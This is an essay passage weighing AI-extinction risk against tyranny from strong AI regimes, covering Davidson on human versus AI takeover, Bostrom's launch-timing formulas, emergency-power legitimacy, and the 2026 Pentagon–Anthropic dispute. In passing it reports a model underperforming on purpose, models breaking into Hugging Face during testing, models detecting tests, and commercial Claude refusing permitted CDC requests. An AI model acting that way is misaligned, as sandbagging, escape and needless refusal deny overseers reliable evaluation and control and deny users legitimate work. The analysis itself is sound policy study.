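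The other common reason for thinking tyranny less bad than extinction is that people might one day get free. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed five years after McMahan's essay. But the philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) had already argued that nobody should count on getting free. A communist world government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons, he wrote, could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed, and the fear that had led people to disarm would then lead them to comply. The Soviet collapse doesn't refute him, because the Soviet Union never had such a monopoly.

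These considerations can be combined to show what a given value of T means. Let v be the value of a future under tyranny, where 1 is the good future that humanity would otherwise have had and 0 is extinction. Let s be the chance of an eventual recovery that restores nearly all of the good future. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, then:

T = (1 − s)(1 − v)

A tyranny in which lives are on balance neither good nor bad, with no hope of recovery, has a T of 1. If life keeps a fifth of its potential value and there is a 10% chance of recovery, T is 0.72. To reach 1.67, the break-even point in the first example, an inescapable tyranny would need a v of −0.67, meaning it would be two thirds as bad as the good future would have been good. For T to be 3, it would have to be twice as bad as the good future would have been good. Such a tyranny is possible, but it requires more than censorship, poverty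 and secret police. People who assign tyranny a T well above 1 have to expect suffering on an enormous scale, or think that suffering counts for much more than happiness.

How much we value future people matters just as much. If their happiness counts fully, extinction destroys almost everything of value, and a tyranny in which life remains worth living is clearly better. Some people think that creating miserable lives is bad but that failing to create happy ones is no loss. For them, extinction harms only the people alive at the time, while a lasting tyranny harms every generation born into it, so T could be in the thousands. For someone who cares only about people alive today, T depends mostly on whether those people would rather be oppressed or dead, and McMahan thought most would rather be oppressed.

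### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

So far, an AI catastrophe has meant extinction. But AI systems that seized control might let people live or go on to build something of value, and then A would be less than 1. When C is zero, only the ratio of A to T matters. In the first example, the regime stops being worthwhile if an AI takeover is less than 60% as bad as tyranny.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) of the research organisation Forethought compares an AI that takes over the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do the same. He thinks there is a serious possibility that the human takeover would be worse. He begins with the average case. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and ordinary life still rewards them when nobody is watching. Developers decide what to reward in an AI, and they can monitor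 its behaviour and even its reasoning far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson finds today's models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

The obvious objection is that an AI that seized power wouldn't be an average one. Its training would have failed badly, so the takeover would be evidence that its values are bad. Davidson accepts this. He pictures two bell curves, one for the values of people and one for those of future AI systems. The human curve is fairly narrow, because most people want familiar things such as friendship and pleasure, while the AI curve is much wider, because nobody knows what such systems will want. Even if the average AI has better values than the average person, the systems bad enough to seize power could be much worse than the people bad enough to do it.

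He replies that whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its ultimate goals than on its willingness to cooperate, obey the law and accept correction. He adds that training could fail to produce that willingness and still partly succeed in producing decent goals. On this view, a takeover would be strong evidence that the AI was unwilling to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

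His other reply is that the same selection applies to people. Somebody prepared to take over the world is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and may also be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might not care about people at all, but it would have no particular reason to torment them. (Davidson allows that some rulers are cruel mainly in order to keep power, and might soften once nobody could threaten them.)

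The evidence since Davidson wrote in January 2025 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance, apparently out of ethical caution, is a mild example of what he has in mind. The models that broke into Hugging Face fit a worry he raises. He expects developers to train future systems increasingly on automated tasks, which reward progress and success more than kindness. He thinks such systems might waste large parts of the future, though he would still expect them to create a good deal of value.

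Readers challenged *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* in its online discussion. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants to kill everyone, while many unintended goals would lead an AI to do so. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might have killed more than 95% of humanity and left the survivors with no power. The first reader answered that this would still be far better than extinction, because the survivors might one day change their world.

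Davidson calls the essay a rough research note and says only that he leans towards its conclusion. It gives a good reason not to assume that any future with humans in charge is better than any future without them. It is less useful for judging a licensing agency or a treaty, because he compares AI with a person who sets out to seize the world. The argument applies most directly to a single state-run project, where one faction might be able to take control of the most powerful AI. Even there, his replies depend on whether a future run by AI has value if people have no say in it or are no longer alive, and someone who thinks it has none will keep A at 1.

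### What does waiting cost?

The examples set C at zero, but a regime that delays safe superintelligence also delays whatever it could do for people who are ill or dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long it would be worth waiting if only people alive today counted. He compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today will eventually die, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

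In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would either kill everyone or cure ageing, and a cure would keep everybody's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching immediately increases life expectancy as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%, but that threshold depends on how much superintelligence is assumed to extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

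The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom adds time. People die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and at a much lower rate m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research progresses. The best launch time is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. At first, another year of safety research may lower the risk of dying in the launch by more than the chance of dying of something else during that year. But the same percentage improvement removes less risk as the risk shrinks, and waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that point comes at a 19% chance of killing everyone. If the risk started at 20%, the best wait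 would be eight months.

Carlsmith thinks the death rate Bostrom uses is much too high, and that ignoring future generations would be a glaring moral omission. His own rule is that delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers AI risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He bases this on yearly losses of 0.75% for people alive now and 0.1% for civilisation.

The table shows the result of putting each rate into Bostrom's formula, again assuming that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. For humanity as a whole, the calculation assumes that safe superintelligence would end the other risks completely. The last row adds a 0.3% yearly chance that the regime enforcing the delay turns into a lasting tyranny as bad as extinction. The 0.3% is an invented figure, roughly the three-percentage-point increase from the first example spread over ten years.

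| What waiting puts at risk | Yearly loss | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait if AI risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | none | 9 years |
| People alive now, at Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 5 years | 20 years |
| Humanity's future | 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years | 38 years |
| Humanity's future, with a risk of tyranny from the regime | 0.4% | 3.7% | 10 years | 25 years |

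With the same AI risk and speed of safety research, the best wait ranges from zero to 22 years, depending on whose loss counts and how fast it accumulates. The right figure for people alive now probably lies between the first two rows, because Bostrom's rate gives the correct average lifespan but overstates deaths in the next few years, while Carlsmith's is accurate today but will be too low as the present population ages.

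The last row is the most relevant to a strong regime. The yearly risk of tyranny is small, but it is three times the background risk of extinction, so it more than halves the best wait when AI risk starts at 10%. The best wait is still about ten years, so a fear of tyranny on this scale is a reason to keep a regime short and make quick progress on safety while it lasts, but not a reason to have no regime.

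An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), also considered humanity as a whole. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He warned that it would be rational for selfish actors who valued their own survival to accept much larger risks, as the top row of the table illustrates.

Bostrom's answers also depend heavily on how people value their own futures, even when the assumptions about AI risk stay the same. With a 50% initial risk that falls by only 1% of its level each year, his basic model favours launching at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. With a modest aversion to gambling with one's life, the best wait is 4.4 years.

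He then drops the assumption that safety research always proceeds at the same pace. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test that system and use it to help with the research. Faster progress at that stage often favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

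That advice assumes the danger begins at deployment. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a powerful system can do harm before its developer deploys it. If a future system could escape during the pause, hurrying to build it would bring forward both the danger and the safety research.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing AI development, and finds that position abhorrent. Haggstrom is 58 and doesn't want to die in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65. Bostrom had already addressed some of this criticism. He says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

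His models don't include a separate risk of tyranny, but he discusses it and thinks it depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading company pauses to use part of its lead for safety work, nobody has to enforce the pause, and it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium with an exemption for national security could push AI into the military and make a coup easier. A tightly enforced international ban might avoid that, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue, so it could become permanent, and its enforcers might gradually build a totalitarian system.

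### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or a worldwide tyranny, so nobody can estimate p or q from past frequencies. Published estimates of the probability of lasting tyranny alone range from 0.003% to 5%, so an expected loss of 0.107 calculated from such inputs is not a measurement. Bostrom himself advised readers not to fixate on the numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when he posted it online.

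Running the calculation backwards is often more useful, because it shows how much a regime could add to the risk of tyranny before it stopped being worthwhile. In the first example, with T at 1, the regime remains worthwhile until it raises that risk from 3% to just over 8%. A critic needs to explain how this regime would add about five percentage points. That would be hard to show for a licensing agency that answers to courts in a country with elections and armed neighbours, but much easier for a world government. The answer is still a judgement, but it concerns a specific institution, and people know much more about institutions than about humanity's future.

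Multiplying average guesses can also give the wrong answer, because the quantities are correlated. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, p is 2% and an AI takeover would be fairly mild, with an A of 0.4. If it is hard, p is 18% and A is 1. The averages are 10% and 0.7, which multiply to 0.07. The true expected loss is 0.094, about a third higher, because takeovers are both more likely and worse when alignment is hard.

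The two dangers may also be connected. The formula treats them as alternatives, but Hook warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". A tyranny that controlled all AI development could build an unsafe system and punish anyone who pointed this out. This would raise p as well as q. Any estimate of how far a regime would reduce AI risk has to include the chance that the wrong people end up running it.

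Guesses about the two dangers can improve, which favours policies that can be changed later. Bostrom modelled a developer who tests a system repeatedly and launches it only when the results are good enough, and this did better than fixing a launch date in advance. Carlsmith also wants decisions to pause or resume AI development to follow the evidence. The tests in Bostrom's model are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Real tests may be less reliable still, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Testing also helps only if somebody is willing and able to act on a bad result.

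Another problem is that very large stakes make almost any present harm or abuse look small. If the future could hold a million times as many people as are alive today, lowering p by one in a million would save, on average, as many lives as there are people on Earth. A government could defend nearly any measure by claiming a tiny reduction in AI risk that nobody could check, and its opponents could block nearly any measure by claiming a tiny increase in the risk of eternal tyranny. The formula gives no way to tell these claims from serious ones, and it leaves out rights that no calculation may override.

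## Can emergency power against an unseen danger be legitimate?

A regime that lowers the total risk may still have no right to rule. A company would not be entitled to seize its rivals' data centres even if it were right that the world would be safer with them under its control. Philosophers call the right to exercise political power legitimacy, and most think it comes from democracy, respect for basic rights or the consent of the governed. A strong regime might set some of these aside because of a danger that nobody has yet seen. One detailed defence of doing so is about climate change, and only part of it applies to AI.

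### Safety before democracy

The political theorist Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, separates two kinds of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, both now and in the future, including from threats that nobody has identified yet. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that its subjects can accept. Most people now take that to mean democracy and individual rights, but in earlier centuries it often meant that the ruler had the right religion or ancestors. His argument runs roughly as follows:

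1. No government is legitimate unless it can keep its citizens safe.
2. Standards of acceptable rule change with time and circumstances, and none of them lasts long without safety.
3. In an emergency, these standards can stop a government from protecting people.
4. When that happens, safety comes first, and the government may relax or suspend the standards as far as the emergency requires.

Mittiga points out that democracies already behave this way. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court during the American Civil War, and many governments delayed elections and banned meetings during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mittiga thinks climate change might justify a government in restricting meat, censoring climate denial or overturning a referendum against a carbon tax. The government would have to show that the measure was necessary, had a reasonable chance of success and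 went no further than the danger required. He means this as a warning to act before such measures become necessary. He also denies that climate action alone could make a fully authoritarian government such as China's legitimate.

People must be alive to enjoy their rights, but it doesn't follow that safety takes priority over those rights, or that a government may take them away to keep people alive. Mittiga discusses the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, who asked for liberty or death, and replies that Henry was attacking authoritarian rule in normal times. That answers Henry, but it doesn't answer someone like Eleanor Roosevelt, who ranked liberty above survival even when the danger was real.

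The general principle applies equally to AI and climate change. A government that let companies build something likely to kill its citizens would fail the most basic test of legitimacy. But Mittiga requires the threat to be serious and credible. For climate change, he can cite measured warming, deaths from heat and a broad scientific consensus, whereas experts on AI still disagree about whether the worst outcome is possible.

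His argument also depends on democracy being the obstacle. Voters have defeated carbon taxes, which raise their bills, but chip controls would cost most voters very little. The likelier obstacles are companies that lobby against the controls and rival states that refuse to join, and suspending elections would remove neither. A legislature can also require licensing and chip monitoring through ordinary laws, which need no emergency to justify them.

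### Is there time to make laws?

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), Nomi Lazar, who studies emergency powers, and Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar, accuse Mittiga and others of confusing a crisis with an emergency. By their definitions, anyone can call a situation a crisis, but only the proper authority can declare an emergency, and only if ordinary means cannot deal with it. The situation must also be urgent, dangerous, sudden and temporary. They think climate change fails the last two conditions because "there is time to make laws". They conclude that people who want to bypass the legislature believe democracy *will not* act, rather than that it *cannot*, and they call this a refusal of democracy.

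They also worry that once emergency rule becomes normal, anybody with a cause could use the powers next. The leaders of Germany's Weimar Republic ruled by emergency decree so often that it came to seem normal, which made Hitler's takeover easier. In a healthy democracy, by contrast, the government may act first in an emergency, but legislators, judges and eventually voters review what it did.

In his reply, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) accepts that emergency powers must be strictly necessary, and notes that he drew on Lazar's earlier work for his limits on them. But he rejects the requirement that an emergency be sudden and temporary. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will probably hit Earth by the end of the century, and preventing a catastrophe would take decades of effort, starting now. He would call that an emergency, though it is neither sudden nor brief.

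The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can justify extraordinary effort, but not that the effort has to bypass the legislature, which would have decades to pass laws. Mittiga's case for emergency powers therefore depends on the legislature being unwilling to act even though it has time.

AI could produce both slow and fast dangers. Companies have been building more capable models for years, and legislators have had time to debate what to do about it. But a particular model could get out of control in days, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests, and an order to disconnect a data centre could not wait for a vote. Lazar and Wallace's test would allow such an order, with review afterwards, but not an open-ended moratorium by decree. If AI begins to speed up its own development, legislators may have only months to respond, but that is a reason to pass laws beforehand.

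Lazar and Wallace's test also requires emergency powers to have a reasonable prospect of working. Because the climate is global, they argue that no single state could justify authoritarian climate rule unless at least the other key states adopted it too. A government that suspended its citizens' rights in order to stop AI development at home would face the same objection if developers abroad carried on.

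### Safety depends on free information

Lazar and Wallace's deeper objection is that authoritarian rule may fail to provide the safety that is supposed to justify it. Rulers who silence their critics, and even their supporters, stop hearing about problems. Chinese officials have turned off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, or placed them in clean areas, and some have cut local electricity to keep emissions figures down. If free speech and elections help a government find out about danger, suspending them makes people less safe, and Mittiga's two kinds of legitimacy can't be traded off so neatly.

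Mittiga answers that nobody has shown that democracies handle climate change better. Almost every government has failed, he says, and the few studies available suggest that corruption or economic development matters more than the type of regime. His 2021 article did, however, cite some evidence in favour of more deliberative democracies. Another reply to Lazar and Wallace, *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), agrees that authoritarianism is not the answer, but adds that carbon interests can capture climate policy in both democracies and autocracies. AI companies might also capture a licensing agency under either system.

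These comparisons leave the overall record unclear, but the argument about information is stronger for AI than for climate change. Outsiders can check claims about warming by measuring temperatures themselves, but most of what they know about dangerous behaviour in AI comes from companies that chose to publish it, employees who noticed something odd, and evaluators such as METR who were free to criticise what they found. A regime that punished people for reporting faults in an approved model would soon learn about fewer of them.

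Mittiga contemplates censoring climate denial, but censoring sceptics of AI risk would be especially hard to defend. Yann LeCun may be wrong to expect AI failures to stay recoverable, but no established body of evidence refutes him. If the alarm is false, sceptics like him are the most likely to notice.

### Would people behind a veil of ignorance insist on democracy?

The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it or even which generation they belonged to. He thought they would guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, including equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that people behind the veil would have reason not to guarantee equal political liberty.

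Since the choosers might belong to any generation, they want rules they would wish all earlier generations had followed. Nobody wishes their ancestors had risked human survival. Yet democracies are poorly suited to dangers that are remote, improbable or complicated. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain little by informing themselves or reasoning carefully about politics, and politicians who want re-election favour policies that bring quick benefits. Some untried system might do better, but nobody knows which. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the choosers have reason to permit "political experimentalism", in which societies may try out some non-democratic systems, such as one that gives more influence to well-informed citizens or one that picks legislators by lot.

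They compare the choice to betting on horses. A bettor with no time to study the horses sees one limp past with casts on three legs. The others could be in worse shape, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

Their experiments would keep freedom of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and the rest of Rawls's requirements, so they are not defending dictatorship. They don't claim that democracy is worse than the alternatives, and they call their reason significant but not necessarily decisive. They set aside Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect, which they consider his most important argument for that liberty.

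Some philosophers think an equal vote should never be traded away. In Mittiga's survey of the field, Allen Buchanan holds that nobody can justify wielding power over equals unless each has an equal say in who wields it. Thomas Christiano regards democracy as the fairest and most effective way for equals to settle disagreements about values. On Buchanan's view, a council of experts that made better decisions about AI would still wrong the people it excluded. Porter and Gibbons reply that unequal power need not imply unequal worth, because judges can already strike down laws and other citizens cannot. But citizens who dislike what judges do can elect legislators to change the law or the constitution, which people who had lost the vote could not do.

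The argument also has a problem on its own terms, because Porter and Gibbons count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe, and voting is one of the ways people get rid of oppressive governments. A political experiment is safe only if its subjects can end it, and Porter and Gibbons leave open how long such an experiment should run and how to judge its success. Anyone who fears lasting tyranny will find it hard to accept their concession that the choosers might have reason to drop other liberties too, if those turned out to hinder protection against existential risk.

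Porter and Gibbons's argument gives less support to a strong AI regime than it seems to. Rawls lets the choosers rely only on well-established facts, and Porter and Gibbons list AI with the wrong values among the risks whose status is still disputed. They base their argument on dangers such as nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics.

### Consent and basic rights

Consent is an older test of legitimacy, but very few governments could pass a strict version of it, because hardly anyone explicitly agrees to be governed. Its defenders therefore often appeal to tacit consent, or to what people would agree to if asked. For AI, the test counts against both sides, because people never agreed to let companies put their lives at risk or to let inspectors or soldiers prevent it.

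Hypothetical consent could justify some controls. A reasonable person would probably accept cheap inspections of data centres if they removed a serious risk of death. Force against a country that stays outside an agreement is much harder to justify. If the United States and China bombed a data centre in such a country, its people would have had no say in choosing the officials who gave the order and no way to remove them, even if both attackers were model democracies.

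Many liberals prefer a rights test, under which a government is legitimate if it protects people's most basic rights and respects them when it uses power. They judge officials by what they do as well as by who elected them. A cap on the number of chips a company may own limits commercial property, which governments already regulate heavily. MIRI's proposals to interview researchers and outlaw some of their work affect privacy and free inquiry, and cameras in every home would leave little privacy. Someone who applies the rights test could accept chip monitoring and reject research controls, even if the calculation of expected loss favoured both. But life is also a basic right, so the same person must care about what AI companies are allowed to build.

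### When success looks like a false alarm

Governments usually justify emergency measures afterwards, by pointing to the danger they overcame. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, observes that this cannot work for a disaster that is only forecast, because if the government prevents the disaster, nobody sees the emergency that was supposed to justify the government's powers.

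A small calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose people think it equally likely that a danger is real or imaginary. If it is real, the chance of catastrophe is 20% a year without a regime. Let s be the chance of getting through ten years safely if the danger is real. After ten quiet years, the probability that it was real all along is:

s ÷ (s + 1)

| What the regime does to the yearly risk | Chance of ten quiet years if the danger is real (s) | Probability that the danger is real, after ten quiet years |
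|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 10% |
| Halves it | 35% | 26% |
| Cuts it by nine tenths | 82% | 45% |
| Removes it | 100% | 50% |

Ten years without an AI disaster are good evidence that the alarm was false if there was no effective regime, but no evidence at all if the regime was perfect, because a perfect regime would have prevented any disaster. The government can therefore call every quiet year a success, its opponents can call it proof that the powers were unnecessary, and nobody can refute either claim by pointing to the lack of disasters.

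Slate resolves this contradiction with a theory of crisis government in which foresight justifies action in advance, rather than approval justifying it afterwards. He draws the theory from the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary, which discusses how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe. A government then no longer needs a visible disaster to vindicate it. But its legitimacy depends on the quality of its forecast, so people need a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones before the disaster comes.

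Mittiga's asteroid would pass easily, because even after a successful deflection, astronomers could calculate that the old path would have hit Earth. Climate scientists can compare their models with decades of temperature records. Nobody can do either for an AI takeover, but researchers can check smaller predictions about what would lead up to one, such as whether models try to escape from sealed test environments, or whether a safety method that works on one model still works on a more capable one.

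Near misses are consistent with both LeCun's optimism and Yampolskiy's pessimism, so the two sides would have to say beforehand which results would change their minds. Such results would also be harder to get under a moratorium than under licensing, because a complete halt stops most of the testing that could produce them.

### When the response is the greater danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risk, think their field pays too little attention to what governments might do in its name. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they use the term "response risk" for the chance that a response to a feared catastrophe does more harm than good. Climate scientists already include responses in their risk assessments, alongside the hazard itself and how exposed and vulnerable people are to it.

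Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their own authority. They write that the real risk in a disaster is that elites will panic or exploit it, and that panic among ordinary people is a myth. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where the executive had more emergency provisions available, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments that rely on such powers may also be worse at helping people.

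Nuclear weapons are their closest precedent for AI. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, and to build a system of military secrecy that weakened democratic control. They doubt that this made the country safer. A book review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar complaint that a state which uses existential threats to justify itself may itself become an existential threat.

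However, Cremer and Kemp do not oppose restraint. They criticise other researchers for treating technological progress as unstoppable and for dismissing bans and moratoriums as unrealistic. They note that a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon seems to have curtailed further research. They also object to Toby Ord's advice to fund research on safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development, because building a dangerous technology to make it safe is a risky response too. Response risk is therefore a reason to avoid a race to build safe AI as well as a police state.

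Their remedy is to democratise judgement about such risks. What counts as a catastrophe, and which risks are worth running to avoid one, depend partly on values, so the small, wealthy and unrepresentative group that studies existential risk shouldn't decide for everyone. Scientists would estimate how likely a disaster is, and a much wider public would deliberate about what to give up to prevent it. One of their examples is Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance, which some people will welcome and others will find appalling.

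Porter and Gibbons would object that the public knows too little. The division of labour partly meets this objection, because a citizen can decide how much privacy a given reduction in risk is worth without understanding machine learning. Porter and Gibbons think that assemblies chosen by lot, with time to deliberate and experts to question, would probably counteract ignorance and irrationality better than the other democratic reforms they consider. But they expect such assemblies to have mostly advisory powers, and suspect that a body that screened out the least informed might do better still.

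### Terms they could accept

Mittiga and his critics disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that they are defending existing institutions as they stand, and their interview with Review of Democracy, *Why eco authoritarianism is not the solution* (2025), covers how well-designed emergency legislation could still be useful. Mittiga now puts his hopes in protest movements and in citizens' assemblies, ideally chosen by lot, that can make legally binding decisions. Together with Cremer and Kemp's call for public deliberation, these positions suggest conditions for legitimate emergency power that most of these authors could accept.

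| Condition | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary law comes first | A legislature passes licensing and chip rules in the normal way, and officials act by decree only when events move too fast for a vote |
| A published standard defines the threat | The law names the test results or incidents that would start a halt, and those that would end it |
| The measure can work | A country that halts development at home also seeks agreement from others that could build frontier models |
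| Powers stay within their purpose | Inspectors may examine chips and training runs, but not political activity |
| Critics stay free | Employees, evaluators and sceptics can publish evidence that the danger is larger or smaller than officials believe |
| The public decides which risks to accept | An elected legislature or a citizens' assembly hears the experts and makes the decision |

Mittiga might resist the protection for critics, but it would be hard to justify censorship about AI under his own test of necessity. Porter and Gibbons would want to allow a decision-making body that doesn't represent everyone equally.

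The hardest case is a legislature that hears the evidence, has time to act and votes against any limits. Under Mittiga's 2021 argument, a government could legitimately impose them anyway if the threat were credible and nothing else would work, while Lazar and Wallace would regard that as the end of democratic government. Mittiga's view would be tempting if astronomers had already plotted the asteroid's path. But informed people still disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, so a vote against limits could reflect an honest reading of the evidence, and a government that overrode it would be relying on little more than its own forecast.

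## How have governments used such powers so far?

In 2026 the United States twice used national security powers against an AI company, both times under existing statutes. In February the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because it would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In June the Commerce Department forced two newer Anthropic models offline, apparently because users could bypass their safeguards. The two cases are some of the best evidence of how a government might run a strong regime, although neither was an attempt to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

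### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because once the Pentagon had a copy of the model, the company could not see what people asked it or shut it off.

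In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

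On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5pm on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the limits. The two designations seem to contradict each other.

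Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

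The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, finished a four-page risk memo the next working day, and Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### What worried the Pentagon

The Pentagon had a serious worry, whatever one thinks of how it acted. Soldiers can't rely on a tool that may refuse to work, or whose supplier may object in the middle of an operation. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. (Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.)

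Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some tasks. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Military versions refuse less, but a future one might contain a restriction that nobody at the Pentagon had noticed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

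Dwarkesh Patel attacked the blacklisting in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, but even he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms as defence secretary. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to his Starlink satellites under a Democratic president, while reserving the right to cancel if he decides Congress hasn't authorised the war. No military could safely depend on that arrangement, even though it might sound reasonable. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, makes much the same point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of mission-critical AI that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations.

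These are good reasons to stop buying Claude, and nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. But they don't justify barring a contractor that makes boots for the army from using Claude for its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's announcement.

The government had a better argument for a narrower ban. Other suppliers might build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so ending one contract would not remove Claude. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, replied that ordinary procurement rules already appear to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael never raised the problem in his memo.

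### One dispute, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each statute sends challenges to a different court. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the wrong official had written the risk assessment, and that officials had ignored the statute's safeguards, which require the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough.

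Much of Lin's evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court, he first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the danger of tampered updates. Meanwhile, the government kept discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority, and left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by lawful means.

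The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. It was considering the designation under the second statute, which has a broader definition.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
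| Whether the supplier needs a bad motive | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. They also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing every system that used it.

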